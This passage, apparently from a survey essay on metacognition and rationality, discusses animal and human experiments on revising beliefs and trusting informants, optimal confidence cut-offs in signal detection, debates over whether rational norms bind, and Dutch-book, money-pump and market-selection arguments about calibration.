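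A 1988 experiment by Cheney and Seyfarth came close to this. They repeatedly played vervet monkeys a recording of one individual's call signalling that another group was nearby, when none was. The listeners came to pay little attention to this individual's call, but still responded fully to the same call from others. They also soon paid less attention to a different call from the same individual, which signals a fight with another group, though they did not ignore it from the start.

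Kidd and colleagues similarly found that children aged three to five gave up sooner when waiting for a reward if the researcher offering it had earlier made them false promises.

### Chimpanzees and evidence about evidence

*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments at a sanctuary in Uganda, the last of which tested undermining defeaters directly.

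The first two experiments, with 15 chimpanzees, compared responses to weaker and stronger evidence. In one, a chimpanzee might hear something rattle in a box and choose that box, then see food through a window in the other box and choose again. On other trials, the order of the clues was reversed. Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) describes the second experiment, in which the weak clue was traces of food behind a box and the strong clue was a rattle. In both experiments, the chimpanzees changed their minds more often when the weak clue came first. A preference for sights over sounds can't alone explain this, because the rattle was the weaker clue in one experiment and the stronger in the other.

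These results show chimpanzees correcting their beliefs sensibly, but an animal can revise a belief without really thinking about the evidence, as Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Live Science for *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence*. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes the next two experiments, which tried to test whether chimpanzees do think about it. In the third, chimpanzees got a strong clue for one box and a weak clue for another, and saw that a third was empty. The experimenter then took away the box with the strong clue. Most chose the box with the weak clue, so they had kept track of more than their best option. In the fourth, they changed their minds more often when a second clue gave new information, such as food dropping into a box, than when the experimenter just shook the same box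 again.

*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes the fifth experiment, which involved 22 chimpanzees. In one version, a chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that location. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it or a clear screen, which left the original evidence intact. In the other version, the chimpanzee heard a rattle before the experimenter revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't. In both versions, chimpanzees were more likely to switch when they learned that the evidence had been misleading. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

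Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate evidence metacognitively, as part of a reflective process. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that the results suggest a "rather complex awareness", but he was agnostic about what the chimpanzees' reflection consists of (*Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*).

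A simpler explanation is that the chimpanzees were reasoning only about boxes, food and stones. Suppose that food is equally likely to be in either of two boxes and that a box with food always rattles when shaken. Suppose also that one box in ten contains a stone that would make the same noise, whether or not there is food in it. After a rattle, the probability that the box contains food is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.91

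The stone would have made the box rattle anyway, so once it appears, the probability returns to 0.5. Even a slight clue could then make the other box the better choice. A chimpanzee could follow this pattern without thinking about evidence.

One possible reply is that chimpanzees responded in the same way to pictures and to sounds, so a general ability to weigh evidence may explain more than separate knowledge about stones and screens. Melis and Monsó use a similar argument to defend the view that apes reason by elimination. The reply seems fair, but it relies on only two kinds of clue. The fifth experiment is the best evidence so far that an animal without language can assess its evidence, but it isn't conclusive.

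The experiment with the rattling box also does not show that chimpanzees can doubt their own thinking. A stone in the box gives anyone who heard the rattle the same reason for doubt, whereas the pilot Amelia's altitude gave only her a reason for doubt. None of these experiments gave an animal evidence that its own judgement was impaired.

The 2026 abstract also describes a newer experiment, in which 22 chimpanzees made a choice and then watched a competitor make the opposite one. The chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did. This suggests that chimpanzees can take a disagreement seriously if they know that the other party is better informed, which may be why they ignored the partner in O'Madagain's experiment. But the statistical support is much weaker here, since a difference this large would arise by chance about 4 times in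 100.

### Toddlers, dogs, pigs and adults

In Schleihauf's experiment, the researchers revealed what was wrong with the evidence. It is harder to work out for oneself that a source is unreliable. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality*, tested whether 36 two-year-olds, 39 dogs and 21 pigs could do this. The subjects watched two people indicate which of two screens hid a reward, which was a toy for the children and food for the animals. One person was always right, and the other was right half the time. These informants first crouched behind a screen, later lifted a container above it, and finally seemed to make a sound on one side. The unreliable informant was always wrong on the first trial with each new action. Subjects who had learned who was unreliable should have distrusted that person's new action straight away.

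None of the three groups distinguished between the informants. They followed both less often as the experiment went on, and the decline was steepest among the children. In four later tasks, subjects had to choose between the informants, and they chose the reliable one 49.8 per cent of the time. They may have concluded that neither informant could be trusted, which would involve assessing evidence, or they may just have become less sure what to do. Blakey and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The results are therefore compatible with sensing uncertainty but are not firm evidence of anything more.

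Language may help here. In an earlier study with spoken evidence, children aged four and five were more likely to give up a belief when they learned that their reason for it was bad. But the task with two informants was difficult even for adults. Blakey, Melis and colleagues (2025), in *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*, gave a tablet version to 120 university students. Half got strong feedback, in which a cross marked a wrong choice and the reward then appeared in the other place. The rest got weak feedback and simply found no reward when they were wrong.

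Adults followed the unreliable informant less often than the reliable one, and the difference was much clearer with strong feedback. Even so, only 20 of the 60 people who got strong feedback clearly learned to treat the two informants differently during the main trials, while 28 went on following both. Of the 60 who got weak feedback, 5 clearly learned to treat them differently and 47 went on following both.

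Some of these followers had probably noticed which informant was unreliable. When they later had to choose between the two, those who had received strong feedback preferred the reliable one. They may not have acted on this earlier because an informant who is right half the time is no worse than a guess, so ignoring her would not have earned them more rewards. The same was true for the toddlers, dogs and pigs.

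The adults also rarely showed the sign that Melis and Monsó look for. On the first trial with each new action, they followed the informants about 94 per cent of the time, even though adults can reflect on how reliable a person is. A toddler or a dog that behaves the same way may have that ability too. The direct choices between the two informants are better evidence that toddlers and animals lack it, because preferring the reliable one was an advantage there. Adults with strong feedback did prefer the reliable informant, while the toddlers, dogs and pigs chose at chance. But adults with weak feedback also failed the first of these tests, so the toddlers and animals may have the ability but have needed clearer evidence of their mistakes.

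## Does the best strategy settle what a rational agent ought to do?

The adults who kept following an unreliable informant made no mistake if they wanted rewards, but did badly if they wanted to show that they knew whom to trust. Judging how well people monitor themselves raises the same difficulty, because a way of expressing confidence can be ideal for one purpose and poor for another.

### The best way to report confidence

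Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, argue that a strategy can be optimal only relative to a particular aim. They work out the best way to report confidence for each of four aims.

The woman from the earlier example judges dots that drift left as often as right. With a sensitivity, d′, of 2 and her cut-off at zero, she gets about 84 per cent of her answers right. If she must also rate her confidence in each answer as "high" or "low", she needs another cut-off, k. She says "high" whenever her sample is more than k away from zero.

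She might, for example, want her reports to match her accuracy, with "high" after right answers and "low" after wrong ones. The best cut-off is then 0, so she says "high" every time. Each answer is more likely to be right than wrong, so any "low" would probably be a mismatch.

Alternatively, she might want to keep "high" for answers that have at least an 84.3 per cent chance of being right. When her sample is at a distance x from zero, the odds that her answer is right are e^(d′x). An 84.3 per cent chance means odds of 5.37 to 1, so she needs the k for which

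e^(2k) = 5.37

This gives k = ln(5.37) / 2, or about 0.84.

The other two aims are to earn points and to separate right answers from wrong ones. She earns 1 point for saying "high" after a right answer, 5.37 for saying "low" after a wrong one, and nothing otherwise. Separation is the share of her right answers marked "high" minus the share of her wrong answers marked "high". Maniscalco and colleagues chose the numbers so that 0.84 is the best cut-off for these two aims as well.

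| Over 1,000 answers | Always "high" | "High" only beyond 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers she marks "high" | 1,000 | 596 |
| Reports that match her accuracy | 841 | 689 |
| Points | 841 | about 1,240 |
| Separation | 0 | 0.46 |

Suppose that she sets her cut-off at 0.4. She will say "high" about some answers that have only a 69 per cent chance of being right, so she is overconfident by the 84.3 per cent target. But she is underconfident if her reports are meant to match her accuracy, because she says "low" about many answers that are probably right. Both criticisms are correct, and studying her eyesight more closely won't show which one matters.

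The choice of aim can even make good self-monitoring look worthless. The clinician Ana feels sure about 65 of her 80 right readings and doubtful about 15 of her 20 wrong ones, so her confidence matches her accuracy on 80 of the 100 scans. A colleague who was equally accurate but never doubted a reading would also score 80. By this measure Ana's doubts add nothing, although they helped a great deal when she used them to decide which patients needed a further test.

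The best cut-off depends not only on the agent's aim but also on how the mind produces confidence. Maniscalco and colleagues simulated an observer whose evidence picked up extra noise after she chose but before she judged her confidence. The noise moved her best cut-off closer to zero if she wanted points and further from zero if she wanted separation. When the evidence faded instead of becoming noisier, the best cut-off moved closer to zero for both aims. Two people with the same aim who are equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones could therefore need different cut-offs.

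### Can evidence choose the standard?

Elqayam and Evans (2011), in *Subtracting "ought" from "is"*, argue that psychologists can't find the right aim by studying how people actually think. They criticise "normativism", the view that we should measure human thinking against a formal system, such as logic or probability theory, and that people ought to conform to it. Often more than one system fits the task, which creates the arbitration problem of how to choose between them.

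Their main example is the psychologist Peter Wason's card puzzle. Four cards show A, G, 3 and 7, and a rule says that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. People have to turn over only the cards they need to check the rule. By the standards of classical logic, they should turn over A and 7, since only a card with an A and something other than a 3 would break the rule. About 10 per cent of people do this. Wason concluded that people are illogical and therefore irrational. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater replied that people pick the cards that tell them most about whether the 3s depend on the As, which makes their choices rational by the standards of information theory.

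In other puzzles, no logical system is the obvious standard for judging people's answers. On an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, somebody says, "I am a knave, and snow is black." Most people say they can't tell whether the speaker is a knight or a knave. Whether they are wrong depends on how a logic should treat a sentence with a paradoxical part, and logicians have proposed many answers.

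An experiment can show which cards people turn over, and perhaps what they are trying to find out. Elqayam and Evans think researchers go wrong when they use such results to support a standard. They reduce Oaksford and Chater's case for probability theory to three steps:

1. People reason roughly as probability theory says.
2. Reasoning this way has served them well.
3. So probability theory is the right standard for reasoning.

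The argument moves from two steps about what is the case to a third about what ought to be. It is like arguing that people shouldn't fly in aeroplanes because they naturally fear heights. Someone could repair the argument about probability by adding that people ought to reason in whatever way serves them well, but she couldn't use the experiments to defend that claim.

Researchers who study confidence face the same problem. If they find that a woman puts her cut-off at 0.84, they can describe her as optimal for the 84.3 per cent target, for points or for separation. Further experiments might show which of these goals she was pursuing, but not whether she should have pursued it.

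Elqayam and Evans accept one kind of "ought", which they call "directive". For example, "You must take the second exit from the roundabout" is good advice to anyone whose destination lies that way. They distinguish this from the "evaluative" ought in "Poverty should not exist", which doesn't depend on anyone's goals. The formulas for confidence are directive, since they specify where to put the cut-off once the aim is fixed.

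Some research on metacognition supports their view that psychologists can do without evaluative standards. In experiments by Valerie Thompson and her colleagues, people gave a quick answer to a problem, rated how right it felt, and then took as long as they liked to give a final answer. The feeling of rightness predicted how long they went on thinking and whether they changed their minds. It didn't reliably predict whether the final answer was correct, and people who changed their minds were often as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. To explain how long they thought, a researcher needs to know how right the answer felt, but not whether it was right.

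### Replies to the arbitration problem

Fuller and Samuels (2011), in *Overselling the case against normativism*, agree with much of this but think it proves less than it seems to. They doubt that dropping normativism would bring the promised benefits, and they object that Elqayam and Evans conceive of rational norms too narrowly. The second point seems right. "Use methods that usually lead to true beliefs" is a norm but not a formal system like logic, and it could explain why we use logic for one task and probability for another. But we still have to decide how much a missed truth matters compared with a false belief, which is why the cut-offs for confidence differ.

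Not every task has rival standards. A commentary published with Elqayam and Evans's article mentions people who commit the conjunction fallacy when they bet, and so give up a chance of winning and get nothing in return. Another commentator, psychologist Ulrike Hahn, says that researchers who choose between logic and probability theory are usually trying to find out which one explains what people are doing. They aren't using the data to prove that the theory is a good standard, because each theory is justified independently. If Hahn is right, many researchers avoid the mistake of deriving a standard from data, but the standard's authority then depends on that independent justification.

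In *Neurath's ship*, Waldmann argues that psychologists can't describe reasoning without norms. For example, we explain why a scientist assigned her subjects to groups at random by saying how a good experiment should be run. Ordinary people rarely know such methods, but they too distinguish true beliefs from false ones and accept corrections. A theory of how one should reason is therefore the natural place to start in explaining what they do. Researchers can then replace the parts of the theory that don't fit people's behavior, as sailors rebuild a ship at sea. They may even have to add influences that nobody would defend as good reasoning. In one study, for instance, people judged wrongdoing more harshly while drinking something bitter.

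Waldmann's point applies well to confidence. If a woman's answer of "high" had nothing to do with trying to be right, it would be odd to call it a report of confidence. But needing a norm to describe an activity doesn't give anyone a reason to follow that norm, just as needing the rules of chess to describe a game doesn't mean that anyone ought to play.

In another commentary, the philosopher Jonathan Weinberg points out that Elqayam and Evans use an evaluative standard themselves. They treat having well-calibrated beliefs as an unproblematic kind of rationality, but calling a belief well calibrated is already an evaluation. Weinberg concludes that evaluation is too deeply embedded in psychology to remove. Elqayam and Evans could answer that calibration is only a match between two numbers, which a researcher can measure without praising it. But "rationality" would then be just a label for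 the match and wouldn't imply that anyone should try to achieve it.

### Norms from natural selection

Biology might supply an aim that nobody has to choose. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that this is why a heart is supposed to pump, and why one that can't is defective whatever anyone thinks of it. She extends the idea to minds, arguing that a belief is supposed to indicate how things are. If feelings of doubt spread because they warned our ancestors of likely mistakes, then those of Ana's colleague Ben, which give him no information about his mistakes, aren't doing what they are supposed to do.

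Proust replies that "supposed to" means only that natural selection favoured hearts for this effect. She concludes that functional norms exist only "in the biologist's eyes", because a function is a fact about history and adds nothing to what the heart physically does now. This argument doesn't seem enough to dismiss functional norms. A promise made last year is also a fact about history, and most people think it still gives the person who made it a reason to act.

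Papineau offers a better argument in *Normativity and Judgement* (Papineau and Tanney 1999). He believes that natural selection designed our beliefs to track the truth, but he denies that this shows they ought to. Selection has arguably designed our knuckles for hitting people, and it doesn't follow that we ought to hit anyone. The same could be true of confidence. If overconfidence helped our ancestors bluff their rivals, a man who overrates his driving may have a mind that works exactly as selection designed it, but that gives him no reason to trust his confidence on an icy road.

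Another way to find norms in nature is to look at how animals correct themselves. An animal that tries something, fails and adjusts seems to treat the failure as a mistake, and a mistake is a departure from some standard. Proust agrees that animals correct themselves, and her own definition of rationality depends on it. But she thinks the only "normativity" here is "bending to constraints". To reach its goals, an animal has to allow for noise in its evidence, just as it has to allow for distances and obstacles, and it can't choose which of these constraints apply. Reaching the goal is good for the animal, but this doesn't make it good in itself. On her view, norms in the full sense appear only when people justify their actions to one another.

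Biology gives us standards that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as the one a cardiologist uses when she calls a heart diseased. These standards apply to us, but nothing in natural selection gives us a reason to comply with them. When we want our minds to work as they evolved to, it is usually because this helps us with something else we care about.

### Why be rational?

Rationality may have an authority that doesn't depend on aims, but the philosopher John Broome is not convinced that people always have a genuine reason to do what rationality requires. He has challenged others to show that they do. Niko Kolodny has argued for the subjective reasons account, on which someone who sees that her attitudes clash will always feel that she has a reason to change them, but the demands of rationality only seem to have authority.

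Nicholas Southwood thinks the demands of rationality have real authority. Coons and Faraci (2010) set out and criticise his proposal in *First-Personal Authority and the Normativity of Rationality*. According to Southwood, each of us has a standpoint made up of our beliefs, desires, hopes, fears and goals. If you intend to read all of Dostoyevsky, your standpoint demands that you make the decisions you think will get you through the books. You can't have a standpoint without regarding it as authoritative, so when you meet its demands, you honour your own authority. Similarly, if Ana wants to avoid wrong diagnoses and thinks she may be about to make one, her own standpoint demands that she check.

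Broome agrees that most rational requirements are relative to a standpoint. But he thinks saying this only restates the requirements, and can't explain why they have authority.

Coons and Faraci use the example of Alan to raise a more direct problem. Alan wants a glass of gin and believes that the glass in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Southwood's view implies that Alan is under a genuine demand to drink the petrol. Coons and Faraci object that what matters to Alan is drinking gin and staying alive, and his belief about the glass is only his best guess about how to do this. Southwood could exclude such beliefs from Alan's standpoint, but its demands would then stop looking like demands of rationality. The best gin in town is at a bar called World of Gin, which Alan thinks is a petrol station. His standpoint would then require him to go there, even though he isn't irrational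 to stay where he is.

Ben was in Alan's position before he saw the hospital's record. He wanted to avoid serious mistakes and believed that his doubts showed where he was likely to make them. From his standpoint, he ought to order tests when he felt unsure, although he would have done better to test everybody.

A defender of Southwood could say that what people ought to do depends on their evidence, and that Alan had every reason to trust the barman. Many philosophers would accept this, and it makes the petrol case less of a problem for Southwood. But it doesn't help with beliefs that have no evidence behind them. Suppose someone comes to believe, for no reason, that humans evolved from apes. On Southwood's view, as Coons and Faraci read it, this belief gives her a genuine reason to reject the literal truth of Genesis. Since every belief entails itself, it also gives her a reason to go on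 holding it, which philosophers call "bootstrapping". In the same way, a man who felt certain of an answer on no grounds would acquire a reason to stay certain.

Broome usually avoids bootstrapping by saying that rationality forbids only the combination of believing that you ought to do something and not intending to do it. You can therefore either form the intention or give up the belief. Coons and Faraci argue that Southwood can't use this solution, because the belief is part of your standpoint. Unless something else in your standpoint conflicts with the belief, giving it up would fail to honour your own authority.

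They also ask why a standpoint should matter just because it is yours. One possible answer is that people deserve respect, including from themselves. But Broome asked for a reason in every case, and self-respect would not always provide one. If someone's goal were to give herself up to slavery or drug addiction, rationality would still require her to take the steps she thought would achieve it, but self-respect would give her no reason to take them.

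These objections don't refute Kolodny's account, and Coons and Faraci suggest that Southwood's proposal may support it. Southwood's description of a standpoint explains well why people can't ignore rational demands while they hold the attitudes that produce them, but not why they should hold those attitudes, which is the harder question for someone whose self-monitoring is poor.

### Wanting the truth

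Papineau looks for the authority in the value of truth. He thinks a true belief, like a fast car, is something people may or may not have reason to want. In his exchange with Tanney, he argues that you ought to reason in reliable ways when you want the truth, or when it is morally important that you have it, and that there is no further, purely intellectual "ought".

Papineau gives two examples. An elderly man knows that he would be upset to learn his real chance of getting cancer, so he avoids evidence that might disturb his hopeful view. A youth has heard that people who think too well of themselves tend to be happier and more successful, so he looks for flattering evidence. Papineau thinks that neither is doing anything wrong. The usual reason for wanting true beliefs is that they help us get what we want, but that applies only to beliefs we act on. If the man can do nothing about cancer,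 this belief won't affect his choices. It also doesn't seem to matter morally if experts are mistaken about who played drums at Elvis's first recording session.

On this view, we also have to weigh truth against other things we want from our beliefs. Someone who spends a month counting the blades of grass in his garden may learn how many there are, but he has wasted his time. The same would apply to checking. Ben has good reason to measure how reliable his readings are, because patients depend on them, but someone who enjoys guessing the names of drummers doesn't need to record her mistakes.

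This is a sensible account of when self-monitoring is worth the trouble, but the "ought" is less simple than it looks. Broome persuaded Papineau, who had thought otherwise, that if you want a fast car and must tune it to get one, it doesn't follow that you ought to tune it. He used a comparison. Necessarily, if John is married, he has a spouse. John is married, but it doesn't follow that he necessarily has a spouse, since he might have stayed single. Similarly, "If you want a fast car, you ought to tune it" is true as a whole, but you can't conclude from it and your wish for a fast car that you ought to tune the car. So the formula for confidence, combined with a wish for points, doesn't yet imply that anyone ought to put her cut-off at 0.84. Papineau accepts that this needs explaining, but says that it is everybody's problem and isn't specific to belief.

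In her exchange with Papineau, Tanney says he has misplaced the norm that beliefs aim at the truth. She thinks this norm is part of what makes something a belief, not an instruction that people follow because they happen to want the truth. A woman who wants the truth might stop visiting her astrologer, but only if she comes to believe that astrology is unreliable. That belief is already true or false, and she already treats it as something to get right. If she needed a desire for truth before truth could be the standard for her beliefs, she would need it for this belief too, and so on without end.

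Tanney compares a false belief to an error in baseball. A fielder who drops the ball has made a mistake by the standards of the game, but she is still playing. Likewise, a person who reasons badly is still reasoning. Norms of thought therefore determine whether beliefs and actions count as successes or failures. If every thought had to meet these norms, there could be no false beliefs or irrational actions.

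This seems right as an account of what a mistake is. The elderly man's hopeful belief will be mistaken if his chance of cancer is high, however little he wants to know. But the account doesn't show that he ought to find out what his chance is. Similarly, a fielder's error counts against her side whether or not she has a good reason to be playing. Tanney might answer that a person can stop playing baseball but can't stop thinking. That's true, but the man is still thinking and has only avoided one question.

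Papineau notes that both of his characters control what evidence they see, and he doubts that people can deliberately refuse to be influenced by evidence they already have. If the elderly man opened a letter with his test results, he could hardly go on believing what he liked. Tanney's and Papineau's views are therefore more compatible than their exchange suggests. Tanney's view explains why a person who has evidence of her own error can't treat it as irrelevant while still trying to settle what is true, and Papineau's explains why she might need some further reason to look for such evidence.

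## Can the threat of loss explain why rational standards bind?

According to Papineau, people usually want true beliefs because true beliefs help them get what they want. If so, perhaps people ought to meet rational standards simply because they will lose out if they don't. Philosophers and economists have two classic arguments of this kind, in which someone with incoherent beliefs or preferences loses money whatever happens.

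### Losing whatever happens

Suppose a woman gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. A bookmaker sells tickets that pay $1 if they win, and she is willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket on either outcome. If she buys both, she pays $1.20 and gets back $1, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If she had given 0.4 to each outcome, the bookmaker could have bought both tickets from her for 80 cents and collected $1 from her.

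Philosophers call a set of bets like this a "Dutch book". Sometimes the mistake is harder to spot. Suppose she gives one horse a 0.3 chance of winning a race and another horse 0.2, but gives only a 0.4 chance to one of the two winning. The bookmaker sells her the two separate tickets for a total of 50 cents and buys the combined ticket from her for 40. If either horse wins, she collects a dollar on one ticket and owes a dollar on another, and if neither wins, no ticket pays, so she loses 10 cents in every case.

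The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to Frank Ramsey, who remarked that a "cunning bettor" could exploit anyone who broke the laws of probability. It rests on two theorems. If the prices someone accepts for bets break those laws, some set of bets guarantees her a loss, and if her prices obey them, no set does. The argument needs the second theorem because there would be little point in obeying the laws if people who obeyed them faced sure losses too.

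A "money pump" exploits preferences that run in a circle. The book *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of a man in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each higher rank brings more prestige for only slightly less money. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because it pays a lot more. The dean charges him $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant one, $20 to swap that for the associate one, and $20 to swap back to the full one. The man is left with his original offer and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the process.

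He could escape if he saw this coming. He would realise that after the second swap he would also pay for the third, and so end up where he started. He would therefore stop after the first swap, with a job he prefers to his original one. But a cleverer dean can exploit even a man with foresight, by announcing three offers in advance:

1. The man can pay $20 now to settle on the full professorship.
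2. If he refuses, he can have the associate professorship for nothing.
3. If he refuses that too, he can have the assistant professorship for nothing, or keep the full one.

The man knows that he would choose the assistant professorship at the last stage. Since he prefers the associate professorship to that, he would take it at the second stage. His choice now is therefore between paying $20 for the full professorship and becoming an associate professor, so he pays. He could have kept the same job for nothing by refusing every offer.

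### Coherent but overconfident

Neither argument applies to someone whose beliefs fit together but who is badly calibrated. Suppose a woman is 90 per cent confident in each of her judgements but right only 70 per cent of the time. Her probabilities of being right and wrong, 0.9 and 0.1, add up to 1, so no bookmaker can guarantee himself a profit. But if she buys tickets for 90 cents each that pay $1 when she is right, 100 tickets will cost her $90 and return about $70. She gains 10 cents on most tickets but loses an average of about 20 cents a ticket overall.

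The amount she loses depends on the prices she meets. At 65 cents the ticket is a bargain and she buys it, as she should. At 95 cents she rightly turns it down. Her overconfidence misleads her only when the price is between 70 and 90 cents. If prices are spread evenly between 0 and $1, and she has to buy or sell at each one, she will do worse than an equally accurate but well-calibrated person by an average of

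(0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04

or 4 cents a ticket. This is exactly the extra penalty she would get under the Brier score.

Metacognitive sensitivity also improves average results. Suppose the clinicians Ana and Ben can each buy or sell 80-cent tickets on their own readings, and each ticket pays $1 if the reading is correct. Ana buys tickets on the 70 readings she feels sure about, paying $56 and collecting $65. She sells tickets on the 30 doubtful ones, taking in $24 and paying out $15, for a total profit of $18. If Ben does the same, he breaks even, because his doubts are unrelated to his mistakes. Both can have coherent beliefs, so we cannot use the Dutch book argument to tell them apart.

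The argument from sure loss can even count against self-doubt. Ian gives each possible value of the trillionth digit of pi a credence of 0.1, so he sells for 10 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is 2. He is bound to pay out the dollar, because it is a mathematical fact that the digit is 2. Dewey, who trusts his hunch that the digit is 2, avoids this loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about someone who has to offer odds on a statement she knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. She might do better to offer extreme odds, but a middling confidence would reflect her evidence better.

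So anyone who wants to defend self-monitoring by appealing to loss should appeal to average loss.

### Do markets remove poor reasoners?

If misjudging one's own reliability loses money on average, competition might drive out people who do it. Economists have used a similar argument to justify assuming that firms and investors are rational. Armen Alchian (1950) gave an early version in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, arguing that firms survive by making profits, whatever reasoning led to them. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road would still be moving, and they would look wise even though they had picked it by luck.

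In Alchian's account, a firm can survive without reasoning well, because it needs only to do better than its actual competitors. He thought that the more uncertain the world, the more likely profits were to go to the "venturesome and lucky" rather than to careful people who gather facts. To show that even long survival doesn't prove skill, he borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair stopping once both players have won the same number of tosses. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

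Later economists worked out when markets do favour accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, analyse traders who bet repeatedly on which of two things will happen. Each trader saves a fixed share of her wealth every round and divides it between the two outcomes according to how likely she thinks they are. Suppose it rains on 70 per cent of days. One trader believes this, while another thinks that it rains on 90 per cent. Every wet day multiplies the second trader's wealth, relative to the first's, by 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29. Every dry day multiplies it by 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33. After ten days, seven of them wet, the ratio has fallen to

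1.29⁷ × 0.33³ ≈ 0.22

of what it was. After thirty such days it is about 1 per cent. The market price of a ticket is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth, so it moves towards 0.7 as the accurate trader gets richer. Blume and Easley point out that wealth shifts between traders just as a Bayesian's credence shifts between hypotheses.

This result assumes that the traders are equally patient. In general, the trader who survives is the one with the highest value of

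log(share saved) − distance of her beliefs from the truth

where the distance is 0 for the accurate trader and about 0.154 for the other. If the accurate trader saves 80 per cent of her wealth each round and the other saves 95 per cent, their scores are −0.22 and −0.21. The trader with the false belief ends up with nearly everything, and the market price settles at 0.9.

Leaving room for error also does not always help in the market. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that, other things equal, Bayesian learners who have not ruled out the truth do better than those who have. Among learners who have not ruled it out, those with fewer unknowns to estimate do better because they learn faster. Someone who considers more possibilities can therefore do worse than someone who considers fewer but happens to include the truth.

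These results hold for "complete" markets, in which people can trade on every possible event. In incomplete markets, selection can fail even when everyone is equally patient. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, explain one way it can fail. Over-optimistic investors push up the price of an asset, and rational investors respond sensibly by spending more now and saving less, so they eventually disappear from the market. Kogan, Ross and colleagues prove that selection works if there is a limit on the economy's resources or on how strongly traders dislike risk, but that the result can't be extended much further.

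Competition is therefore an unreliable test of reasoning. Even where it works, the people who lose do not always deserve to. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) describes circumstances in which it is better to restrict trading when people's beliefs differ. There would be less reason to protect traders from ruin if it were simply what their mistakes deserved.

### Refusing to bet

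The easiest way to avoid a Dutch book is not to bet. The woman who gives 0.6 to both rain and no rain can decline the bookmaker's bets, or may never meet a bookmaker. She might also meet a generous one who buys both tickets from her for $1.20 and collects only $1, leaving her 20 cents richer whatever the weather. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book". If the possibility of a sure loss gives her a reason to be coherent, then by the same reasoning she seems to have a reason to stay incoherent, since she could also make a sure gain.

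Hájek also suggests a reply, which is to assume that people accept bets that are better than fair as well as fair ones. Coherent people can then take the generous bookmaker's offer too, so incoherence exposes a person to sure losses without giving her any sure gains that coherent people would miss. This answers the Czech book argument, but an incoherent person can still refuse to bet.

It is also unclear that she should pay 60 cents for each ticket. In a paper on this objection, Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, explains that the price that maximises expected utility often differs from the one that matches a person's credence. If she pays 60 cents for the ticket on rain, she gains 40 cents if it rains and loses 60 if it doesn't. By her own credences, the expected result is

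0.6 × 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.60 = −0.12

so she should refuse. The most she should pay is 50 cents. At that price the two tickets would cost her $1 and return $1, and she would lose nothing. Pettigrew suggests that rationality might still permit her to pay the higher price. But permission to make a losing bet is a weaker charge against her beliefs than an obligation to make one.

Many defenders of the argument say that the bets only illustrate an inconsistency. The woman values the two tickets at a total of $1.20 when she considers them separately, although together they are worth $1. *Money-Pump Arguments* likewise treats the man's circular preferences as the fault, since paying the dean is sensible given those preferences. This is probably the best defence of both arguments, but it no longer explains rational standards by the threat of loss. If incoherence is a fault even in someone who never loses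 money, we still need to answer Broome's question of why she ought to avoid it.

Refusing to bet offers less protection against average loss. Ben can stay away from bookmakers, but with every scan he must either risk a wrong diagnosis or pay for a test. This makes his choices much like bets, even though no one is trying to exploit him.

### Reasons that depend on what people want

The prospect of losing on average gives people a reason to monitor themselves only if they care about what they would lose. Someone may knowingly buy overpriced tickets because the money goes to charity, or bet on her own team because it makes the match more exciting. Saving a few cents gives her no reason to correct her confidence.

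Pauer-Studer (2007), in *Instrumental Rationality versus Practical Reason*, distinguishes the principle that people should take effective means to their ends from the principle that their end should be their own advantage. The first seems self-evident, but the second doesn't follow from it and needs its own justification. On this view, an economist who answers that rational people do care about their own gain confuses the two. Even following the first principle doesn't make an action rational overall. Pauer-Studer takes up Amartya Sen's example of a man cutting off his toes. He would be more effective with a sharp knife than with a blunt one, but we wouldn't call him rational for using it.

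Another problem for the appeal to loss is that overconfidence is sometimes profitable. In their survey, Blume and Easley describe a 1990 model by Bradford De Long and colleagues in which traders with false beliefs can earn higher expected returns because they take more risk. If overconfidence is wrong because it loses money, it should be right when it's profitable. Blume and Easley note that higher expected returns don't guarantee survival, but a trader might reasonably care more about the returns.

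A partial reply is that, in the ticket example, a well-calibrated person does at least as well on average as a poorly calibrated one at every price, so someone who doesn't know what choices she will face has good reason to aim for calibration. Overconfidence helps only through its side effects, such as making people save more or take risks they would otherwise have been too cautious to take. But someone who cares only about her total gains and losses has no reason to ignore those side effects.

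### Self-interest and the norms behind it

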